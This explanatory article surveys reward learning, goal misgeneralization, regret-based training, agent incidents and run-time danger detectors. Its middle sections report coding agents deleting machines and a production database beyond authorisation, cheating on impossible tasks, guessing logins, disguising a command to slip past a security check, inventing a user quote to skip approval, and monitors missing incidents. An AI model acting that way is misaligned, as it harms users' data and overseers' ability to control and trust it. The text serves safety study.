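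In the hardest version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements for each cell. The cautious robot still avoided the lava, because the lava's measurements were unlike those of dirt or grass and many plausible rewards penalised them. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a program that had to label every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes labelled lava as the target. The method would not help the car that cannot tell an ambulance from a large white car.

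The cautious robot also avoids good surprises. In the example above, it would reject the lava cell even if the true weight were +5, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. They expect that better results will depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions. The candidate rewards must also include one close to the true reward. If the only features were the amounts of red, green and blue in each cell, there might be no set of weights that penalises lava and treats the other terrains correctly. Planning with many rewards at once is slow, so *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) uses human demonstrations to compute a single cautious reward before the robot starts work.

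### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Even with a correct reward, a policy can learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ran past it to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. The agents had learned a proxy goal, moving right, which had matched the intended goal perfectly in training. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

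Unlike Alice's robot, which earns a high score under her reward while it drives through lava, the CoinRun agent earns a low score because the reward still counts only coins.

An agent that stays competent in a new situation can do a lot in pursuit of the wrong goal, whereas one that loses its competence may do little. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that some standard remedies can make this problem worse. For example, improving the world model an agent uses to plan makes the agent less clumsy, but also better at reaching a wrong goal.

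Occasionally a person can spot the problem by reading the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy trained on a grid where the goal and the lava never moved. The policy was a decision tree, which is much easier to read than an ordinary neural network, and it showed that the agent had learned to solve that one layout but not the general task.

### Levels that separate the proxy from the true goal

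*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of when a policy can learn a goal that fits only the training situations. In the main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. For example, when the cheese is in the corner, a mouse that takes the shortest path to the corner also takes the shortest path to the cheese. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has a true return more than a chosen amount *C* below the best possible. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner, stay there and never reach the cheese.

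Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. Training seldom finds a perfect policy, so assume it accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. By Theorem 1, if α is no larger than ε, at least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy on every level. Such a policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α.

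For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, a mouse that always ignores the cheese loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best return could produce that mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in every level the mouse meets in use, it loses more than *C* per level on average. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn.

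### Minimising the worst regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on regret instead of average return. Regret is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible policy on a level θ:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here *V* is the expected return under the true goal. Minimax expected regret looks for the policy with the smallest regret on whatever mix of levels Λ is worst for it:

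$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

In practice, a second program called the adversary picks levels on which the policy has high regret, and the policy trains on them. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks levels where the cheese is away from the corner, even if such levels were originally rare. Once the mouse has learned to find the cheese, those levels produce little regret, and the adversary has to find others where regret is high.

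By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible return on every mix of levels that the adversary could have chosen. The policy can see the whole level, so some policy has zero regret on every level and the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on each level, whether common or rare. The mouse that ignores the cheese does not meet this bound when ε is small, because its worst regret can be close to 1 even though its average regret in training is at most 0.01. The guarantee is weaker when the policy cannot see everything that matters, because some regret is then unavoidable.

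An adversary trained to pick the levels with the lowest return can choose mazes where walls cut off the cheese. The mouse earns nothing in these mazes whatever it does, so it learns nothing from them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner task, about 80% of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable for most training mixes, and the resulting policies performed badly even with the cheese in its usual place. An adversary trained to maximize regret is not rewarded for choosing unsolvable levels, because even the best policy earns nothing on them and the regret is therefore zero.

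### The three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary and regret-based training on three tasks. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the policies on distinguishing levels.

| Task | True goal | Proxy | Distinguishing levels | Share below which ordinary training failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
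| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Cheese usually outside the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish usually apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys too | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

Ordinary training drew levels at random from the mix. Below these shares, policies trained this way still did well on non-distinguishing levels and pursued the proxy effectively on distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills.

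The simpler regret-based method stored the levels with the highest regret and trained on them again. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also edited stored levels to produce similar ones, for example by moving a wall. The team measured regret either with a program that solved each level exactly or by comparing the agent's current return with the best return it had achieved on that level.

In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded when distinguishing levels made up 1% of training. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero, even 0.001%. In the dish task, longer ordinary training helped when the share was 0.1%, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

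The other regret-based methods also failed when distinguishing levels became rare enough, because the adversary seldom or never found them. When the share of these levels was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

In the keys and chests task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. With only three chests, an agent rarely gets a high return by luck, so its best past return was too low a standard and its regret was underestimated. As a result, the adversary selected too few of the levels the agent most needed to train on.

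This problem matters outside the mazes because calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best policy, which is what training is meant to find. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that practical methods in complex environments must use rough substitutes. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report that current substitutes fail to identify challenging levels, and propose one that identifies them better.

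The 10% and 1% thresholds are not general safety limits either. In the dish task, the mouse's observations included six copies of the dish but only one of the cheese, to make the proxy easier to learn. With one copy of each, even ordinary training somewhat resisted the proxy at small shares.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that regret also fails to separate harm from missed benefit. Suppose two houses are each worth 100 points without a robot. In the first, the best robot would raise this to 150, but the actual robot does nothing, so its regret is 50. In the second, the best robot would raise it to 105, but the actual robot floods the kitchen and lowers it to 60, so its regret is 45. An adversary looking for high regret would concentrate on the first house. Perfect training would fix both robots, but if training stops early, the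 second may still flood the kitchen.

Marklund and colleagues instead compare the result with what would have happened without an agent. They judge how catastrophic a loss is by how far it moves the world towards a state unrelated to what people want.

### Predicting what an agent will pursue

Developers who cannot rule out a wrong goal might at least predict it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Some agents trained on one goal, such as a red cross, and others trained on one goal and then another. The main analysis covers 108 agents, each with a different training history. Brown and Young tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes that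 no agent had trained on.

Training did not determine how an agent should choose between two such objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of an agent's comparisons. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, though an agent trained on red diamonds mainly pursued red objects.

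Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value *v* is the sum of its features' values. The chance that an agent reaches object *a* before object *b* is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. Training raises the value of the goal until the agent pursues it reliably, and then has little further effect.

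In a simplified version, suppose this happens at a value of 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trained on a red cross learns to value red at 1 and the cross shape at 1. If its next goal is a red ring, it already values the ring at 1 because it is red. Training splits the missing point equally between red and the ring shape, which brings red to 1.5 and the ring shape to 0.5. The red cross is now worth 2.5 and the red ring only 2. Offered both, the agent would go to its old goal 59% of the time and its new one 36%.

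In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a worthless second object in the maze. From the training history alone, it predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage. On a measure that excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figures were 79.0% and 71.7%. These percentages are for the same agents used to fit the model, but its error was barely higher on training histories held back from the fitting.

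Goals in these mazes are thus fairly predictable, but the researchers knew every colour and shape that could matter. Developers of a larger system would first have to guess which features its goals depend on. The experiments also used only one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one training run per history. Even in the mazes, about one prediction in eight was wrong, which is too many if a wrong choice could be catastrophic.

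### Whether the reward is right in rare levels

Regret-based training needs a correct reward in the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. In their mazes, a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese, but in a real task, designers have probably thought least about the rarest situations.

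Searching for levels with high regret can do harm when the reward is wrong. Under Alice's written reward, the route through the lava scores 1 and the route over the grass scores 0.8. A robot that happens to avoid the lava therefore has a regret of 0.2, so an adversary could select the lava levels and train the robot to drive through the lava. The better the adversary is at finding rare levels, the more a mistake in the reward on those levels matters.

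Developers may not know whether a model behaves badly because its reward was wrong or because it learned the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions a conjecture that InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions, answered questions such as how to commit crimes because it had learned the wrong goal. If so, more training on such questions should help, but if the reward favoured those answers, more training would reinforce them.

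Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels, much as inverse reward design treats the value of lava as uncertain. A developer could then search for levels where plausible rewards disagree and decide what the agent should do in them before training on them. This is possible only for levels the developer can produce before the agent is put into use. In other levels, the agent has to recognise at run time that its situation is new, and then act cautiously or ask a mentor.

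## Failures in deployed software agents and driverless cars

Agents at work on real computers sometimes guess when they should ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the language model, describes a case that the company found in 2026 while monitoring its own staff's sessions. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent that could edit files and run commands by itself, to delete three remote machines. When the agent could not find them where it looked, it picked three others without asking, shut down the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone.

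### The choice, the permissions and the backups

A better-known loss happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to its founder, the coding tool Cursor, running the language model Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the company's system when a credential failed. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The deletion took about nine seconds and removed the production database, which held live customer data.

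Reinforcement learning could explain only one cause of the loss, the agent's choice to delete something without checking what it was. The other two causes were that the token PocketOS had created for managing web addresses also allowed deletions, and that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. If any one of the three had been different, the company would have kept its database or restored it within hours.

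OpenAI's case divides in the same way. The agent chose the substitute machines, its access covered machines that the user had not named, and there was no other copy of the unsaved work. A policy that guesses wrongly once in a thousand tasks does far more harm when people can't undo its deletions.

The PocketOS founder also asked the agent for an explanation and published its reply, a confession listing the rules it had broken. Breunig argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026) that a model's apology is not evidence of anything. The model writes it after the event, from the same log anyone else can read, and would probably produce an equally fluent confession whatever had caused the deletion.

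### Rates from the developers' own tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had documented this tendency two months before the PocketOS loss. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model sometimes took risky actions without first asking permission. By Anthropic's measures, the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, came closer than any earlier one to behaving as the company intended. Yet Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from it as "very low, but higher than for previous models", because people gave it more work to do alone and it was better at getting around restrictions.

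Anthropic calls a model's behaviour reckless when it ignores explicit or common-sense safety constraints, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. If so, these failures are not simply mistakes about what the user allowed.

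The rates that the developers report vary enormously with the test:

| Model | Setting | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coding problems with no legitimate solution | Cheating | 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt against it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible tasks on a computer desktop | Cheating | 13.3%, or 3.8% with a prompt against it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Desktop tasks behind a login screen, with no password supplied | Trying to guess the login | 100% |
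| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same tasks | More serious tampering | About 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Ordinary use and tests inside Anthropic | Working around restrictions | Under 0.01% of monitored completions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding tasks with a user's changes planted in the files | Avoiding overwriting those changes | Score of 0.83 out of 1 |

The Mythos Preview figures come from *Reward Hacking*, another page of those notes. Impossible tasks are useful for testing because an honest agent has to stop and report failure. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more often on both kinds. On the desktop tasks, the cheating rate was 31.6% with a prompt against cheating and 24.0% without it, so telling an agent not to cheat is not a dependable substitute for training it not to.

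Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair describes the cases behind the figure of under 0.01%. In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval for a deletion that would free computing power for its experiment. It quoted the user as asking it to bypass the limit, but the user had never written those words. In another case, a faulty security check was blocking routine commands, and the model rewrote one so that the check would not recognise it. Auto mode, an automatic filter on the agent's actions, blocked the rewritten command.

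Even a rate this low adds up over long tasks. If the rate were 0.01%, its upper limit, and the actions were independent of each other, a job that takes 500 completions would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one such action. The true rate is lower, and many of the actions were harmless, but a rate per completion can make the risk seem smaller than a rate per job would.

Anthropic also ran a broad audit before release. A second model simulated the user and the surrounding software in about 4,100 sessions, based on some 2,100 scenarios, and another model scored the results. Some scenarios continued real sessions in which a model had done something destructive. Mythos 5.1 ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models, but it bypassed required human approval slightly more often than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic considers these scores useful mainly for comparing models, because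 the designers chose scenarios likely to provoke misbehavior.

OpenAI tried to estimate behaviour in ordinary use more directly. It took the openings of real coding sessions by its staff, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them, and used another model to simulate the files and tools. A monitor graded each continuation from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and OpenAI saw a similar increase in real internal use. It never reached level 4, which requires a broader harmful plan. The simulation was fairly realistic. A model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

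The overwriting test is a less clear comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on it, slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts that urged caution, and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. Both models scored 0.44 when they had to preserve the user's changes and also finish the task correctly.

In realistic workplace tests, OpenAI found the newer GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls. But when Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it raised its overall estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the next version's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and tentatively agreed that the risk was still low.

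### When guessing costs nothing

The login screens in the table come from a mistake in training. Anthropic trains its models by reinforcement on tasks in which they operate a computer desktop. A small fraction of these tasks opened at a login screen, but the instructions contained no password. The model could earn the reward by guessing a common login combination, such as "admin" and "admin123", or by creating a new access key to get past the screen.

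Suppose an agent earns 1 point for finishing the task and 0 for either failing or stopping to ask. If a guess works with probability *p*, guessing has an expected reward of *p* and asking has an expected reward of 0, so the agent does better by guessing whenever *p* is above zero.

Training can reinforce even a guess that rarely works. Suppose a guess works 2% of the time, and the algorithm compares attempts in groups of 16 and reinforces the better ones, as Çağatan and Zhao's did on the island task. About 28% of the groups will contain at least one success, and in those the algorithm reinforces the lucky guess and discourages the attempts that stopped to ask, along with the failures. In the other groups every attempt scores 0, so training doesn't push the model back towards asking.

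A designer can change this by subtracting *c* points for an error and giving *s* points for stopping to ask. Acting is then better only if

$$p - (1-p)\,c > s \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c+s}{1+c}$$

| Penalty for an error, *c* | Reward for asking, *s* | Chance of success above which acting is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | 0 | 90% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 30% |
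| 1 | 0.3 | 65% |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to factual questions. Most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that answers "I don't know" when unsure. The paper proposes that a test state how confident a model should be before answering and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. A required confidence of 75% calls for a penalty of 3 points, as in the table.

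Experiments suggest that such rewards change behaviour. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues rewarded correct answers, penalised wrong ones and gave admissions of ignorance a score in between. Across four sets of factual questions, their models gave 28.9% fewer false answers than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a probability *q* that its answer was right. The reward was 1 or 0 for the answer, minus the squared difference between *q* and that result. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is

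$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

This expression is highest when *q* equals *p*, so overstating or understating confidence loses points. At that point it equals *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model is also rewarded for choosing the answer most likely to be right. This training made the models' stated confidence much more accurate with no loss of correct answers, whereas ordinary training made their confidence less accurate. But a stated probability does not stop an agent from acting, so someone still has to decide how sure the agent must be before it deletes a file.

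Rewarding caution can also reduce the number of correct answers. On factual questions without access to reference material, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1's net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, only about half of the extra answers were right, so their value depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

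If *s* is large, an agent can earn steady points by asking about everything and may never learn the task. Similarly, a heavy crash penalty can teach a car to stay parked. OpenAI has a test for agents that ask for unnecessary permission, which it treats as a way of avoiding the task.

A penalty for errors does not apply when an agent guesses a password correctly, because opening the account counts as a success and earns the full point. The designer therefore has to penalise the unauthorised act itself, which is possible only when a monitor catches it. If a guess would succeed 80% of the time and the monitor catches one guess in ten, the penalty has to exceed 8 points to remove the incentive to guess. If the monitor catches half, the penalty only has to exceed 1.6 points. If the agent learns to hide its guesses, the monitor catches fewer of them and the required penalty rises again.

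### How much to blame on reinforcement learning

The login tasks show that the incentive existed, but not that it caused the behaviour. When Anthropic built new login tests without the training flaw, every production Claude model tried to guess in every attempt. This is consistent with the habit spreading from the flawed tasks to new ones. But because every model tried to guess, the test cannot show what a model trained without those tasks would have done.

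The wider audit gave more evidence that the training was at fault. About half of the desktop environments either rewarded cheating or left an obvious opening for it, and Anthropic removed them from later training until it could repair them. It had checked new environments before use, but with older models that were too weak to find some of the loopholes, and it had not rechecked old environments as its methods improved. An unchanged reward that works for one model can therefore fail for a more capable successor.

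Elsewhere in training, in a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in only about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Every model tried to cheat far more often, in roughly 20% of episodes or more. A failed attempt earns no reward, but the reward does not discourage trying.

Some failures may have causes other than reinforcement learning. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic distinguishes between behaviour that training directly rewarded, behaviour that spread from something milder, and habits that the model picked up when it first learned from large amounts of text. It attributes a well-known test result, in which Claude models resorted to blackmail, to this initial learning from text. OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol takes more unwanted actions partly because it is more persistent when users set it to its highest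 reasoning effort. Training may have produced that persistence, but OpenAI has also seen stronger effects when the instructions emphasise it.

Four more serious incidents also have no clear training cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models reached real outside systems during security tests that were meant to be sealed off. Anthropic found recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the model continue its task. It looked for a single root cause but found none. The biased reasoning appeared in training records but did not become more common during training, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. Adding training tasks aimed at good conduct reduced it.

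### Waymo's freeway closures and its crash record

Driverless cars give a different kind of evidence because their operators count miles as well as accidents. On 11 November 2026, California barred the cars of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports these events alongside the company's overall record. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

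These findings are compatible. Nobody was hurt in the incidents at the closures, so they would add nothing to a count of injury crashes. The record also averages over a huge number of ordinary miles, and freeway roadworks are a tiny part of them, so the cars could handle roadworks badly and still have an excellent average. Every car in a fleet with the same software may make the same mistake at the same closure, as several did here, whereas human drivers mostly misread road signs independently of each other.

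Even 270 million miles provide little evidence about the rarest accidents. A kind of crash that happens on average once in 100 million miles would still have a 7% chance of not occurring in that distance. The 82% figure is strong evidence about common injury crashes on the roads where Waymo operates, but much weaker evidence about rare disasters or new kinds of road.

Waymo combines reinforcement learning with other methods. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues from Waymo and its partners trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded human driving. Imitation alone worked well in ordinary traffic, which the recordings covered thoroughly. Adding reinforcement learning with a simple reward for safe driving reduced failures in the most difficult situations by over 38%. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a similar approach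 on a larger scale. The driving system practises in simulation, where it receives rewards and penalties, and other parts of its training use recorded driving.

In the 2022 study, reinforcement learning made driving safer in rare situations. The mistake at the closure might have come from a reward that gave too little weight to cones and patrol cars, from a simulator with too few closures, or from something unrelated to learning, such as an outdated map or poor advice from a remote assistant. What Waymo has published about its training methods is not enough to determine the cause.

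### What incident reports leave out

A failure rate cannot be calculated from a report of one deleted database, because nobody has counted the databases that agents worked on without harm. Developers can calculate rates, but mainly from their own tests and their own staff's use. OpenAI warns that its internal results do not directly measure safety outside the company, where people use the model differently. Tests can also overstate the risk. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw Claude Mythos 5 take unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), but the testers had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards and given the model internet access.

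Causes are hard to establish even with complete records. In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three of its security incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had rerun parts of the sessions with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. It concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what it wrote.

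Users outside the company have less information about why a model fails. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately limited the model's help with some AI research without telling users, but withdrew the practice after criticism. Breunig connects the resulting distrust with later accusations that Claude was sabotaging people's projects. Users who received poor code from Fable 5 could not tell whether the cause was a hidden safeguard or a fault in the model.

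Some failures never come to light, or do so only by accident. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its security tests and found three incidents. It came across records of a fourth seven months after the event, while collecting material for an outside investigator. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In another test, an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then looked back and found that Fable 5 had used the same loophole earlier, unnoticed.

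Automatic monitors can miss incidents too. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents. Those that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that could block actions while the model was running caught that behaviour reliably.

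## Detecting at run time that a situation is new or dangerous

A monitor that can block an action helps only if something triggers it in time. One person can't watch every step of a thousand robots, so many designs let the system work alone and call a person when a score crosses a threshold. The score may come from the policy itself, from a comparison with the training data, or from a separate model that predicts accidents.

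### Signals from the policy's own output

A policy network gives each available action a number, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The confidence score can measure the highest probability, the gap between the top two, or how evenly the probabilities are spread. If an agent gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, the gap is 0.84. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the gap is only 0.05, and the agent would probably ask for help.

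These probabilities reflect how strongly training favoured an action, not how familiar the situation is to the agent. An agent that has learned to run right in CoinRun may assign almost all of its probability to running right even when the coin is behind it. An even split can also be harmless, for example when two routes around a pillar are equally good.

A second signal is disagreement within an ensemble of networks, which would ideally agree where the training data determine the answer and differ elsewhere. In Kenton and colleagues' CoinRun test, this signal helped mainly after training on very few levels and one step before the agent reached the lava.

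Disagreement among the networks gives no warning when they all make the same mistake. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, tested disagreement among five networks on four simulated control tasks. Its AUROC scores were between 0.48 and 0.74. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random abnormal step as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often made similar, overconfident predictions in abnormal states.

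### Signals from a comparison with training

A third kind of detector stores the states from training and measures how far the current state is from the nearest ones. This works best when the state is a short list of meaningful numbers, such as joint angles. It works less well with camera images, because harmless new wallpaper changes far more pixels than a small patch of lava.

On three of the four control tasks, the distance detector scored between 0.78 and 0.92 against strong disturbances. It scored 0.49 on the fourth, which was balancing a pole on a moving cart. The opening moments of each episode, while the cart moved into position, made up a small part of the data, so they looked unusual even though nothing was wrong. The policy also corrected the disturbances so well that the cart stayed in familiar positions.

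Haider and colleagues proposed a fourth signal, the prediction errors of a learned dynamics model. Five networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each samples 200 predictions, and after the action the detector compares all 1,000 with the actual next state. In their tests, the smallest of these errors worked best as the measure of novelty, because one accurate prediction is enough to show that the step was normal. This detector scored between 0.85 and 0.96 on the same four tasks.

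It can respond only after an action has had an unexpected effect, which is too late if the first such action is fatal. It also misses unusual positions where the physics is normal, and disturbances that are small at each step but persist, such as the slight error caused by a smudge on a camera lens.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) designed DEXTER, a detector of new situations, in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*. It takes the last ten observations and calculates many statistics for each measured quantity, such as the number of peaks and how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. An isolation forest then repeatedly splits the data at random points. Unusual data end up alone after fewer splits, so the anomaly score $A_t$ is based on the number of splits needed.

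A second version keeps a running total of how far the score exceeds its normal average $\bar A$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + A_t - \bar A)$$

A detector can keep a running total of how far each score exceeds the normal average and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. If the normal average is 0.40 and a smudge raises the score to 0.45, a detector that responds only to a single score of 0.60 never raises an alarm. The running total grows by 0.05 per step and passes a threshold of 1 after 21 steps.

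Nasvytis and colleagues tested both approaches on noise that kept the same strength but changed from independent errors to errors that depended on earlier ones. On a plain series of this noise, DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83 for two patterns, while the dynamics model scored about 0.5. The dynamics model with a running total needed only one to three steps to detect a sudden, severe disturbance to the cart and pole, while DEXTER needed 50 or more. They suggest combining the two approaches.

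### Predicting the accident itself

A sixth kind of signal comes from a classifier that has learned from past accidents. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) builds one for agents that use Q-learning. It rounds the agent's estimated return for every action and groups states whose rounded values match. In a motorway driving task, this reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) then uses the groups the agent has visited in the current episode to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a safety violation.

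In 1,000 new episodes per task, the classifier predicted all 99 violations in the cart and pole task, with 11 false alarms. It also predicted all 132 violations in a task where a car in a valley had to climb a hill, with two false alarms. On the motorway, it predicted 40 of 59 collisions and raised 46 false alarms. The motorway alarms came about three steps before the collision on average, and the latest came one step before.

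This approach needs examples of accidents, so it cannot learn about a kind of accident that never happened in testing. It also relies on the agent's own estimates of return, so it misses the same dangers the agent misses, for example if the agent cannot tell an ambulance from any other large white car.

### New is not the same as dangerous

The first five signals measure unfamiliarity or uncertainty, while an overseer wants to know about danger. New wallpaper is unfamiliar but harmless. The slippery short cut beside the lava is dangerous, but a novelty detector would not flag it if the agent had taken it thousands of times in training.

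The cart and pole task was a clear case of a situation that was new but not very dangerous. The dynamics model detected strong disturbances with a score of 0.96, its best result, but the policy lost only 2% of its reward under them. Calling a person would therefore have achieved almost nothing.

Accident predictors are least reliable in situations unlike their training data, so replacing novelty detectors with them does not solve the problem of recognizing danger in new situations. Using both can help, because the higher the novelty score, the less reason there is to trust the predicted risk, whether that risk is high or low.

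### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose one step in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of dangerous steps and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In a million steps, it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous steps and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, which is about 111 false alarms for each real one.

If a robot takes one step per second and a person needs 30 seconds to check an alarm, the checks take up 84 of every 278 hours of work. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about 0.009% of safe steps. The AUROC doesn't measure any of this, because it doesn't depend on how common danger is.

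The motorway classifier looks better on this measure, since 40 of its 86 alarms were real, but nearly 6% of the test drives ended in a collision. If only one drive in 10,000 ended in a collision and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 720 false alarms for each real one.

A flood of false alarms can still be worthwhile if an accident is bad enough. In the first example, checking an alarm pays off when an accident is more than about 112 times as costly as a check, assuming that the person always prevents it. The right threshold depends on the same ratio. This table compares three possible settings of an imaginary detector over a million steps, with the cost of one check as the unit:

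| Dangers caught | Safe steps flagged | False alarms | Total cost if an accident costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 | If it costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 49,995 | 50,200 | 51,100 | 60,100 |
| 90% | 1% | 9,999 | 11,100 | 20,100 | 110,100 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 5,100 | 41,100 | 401,100 |
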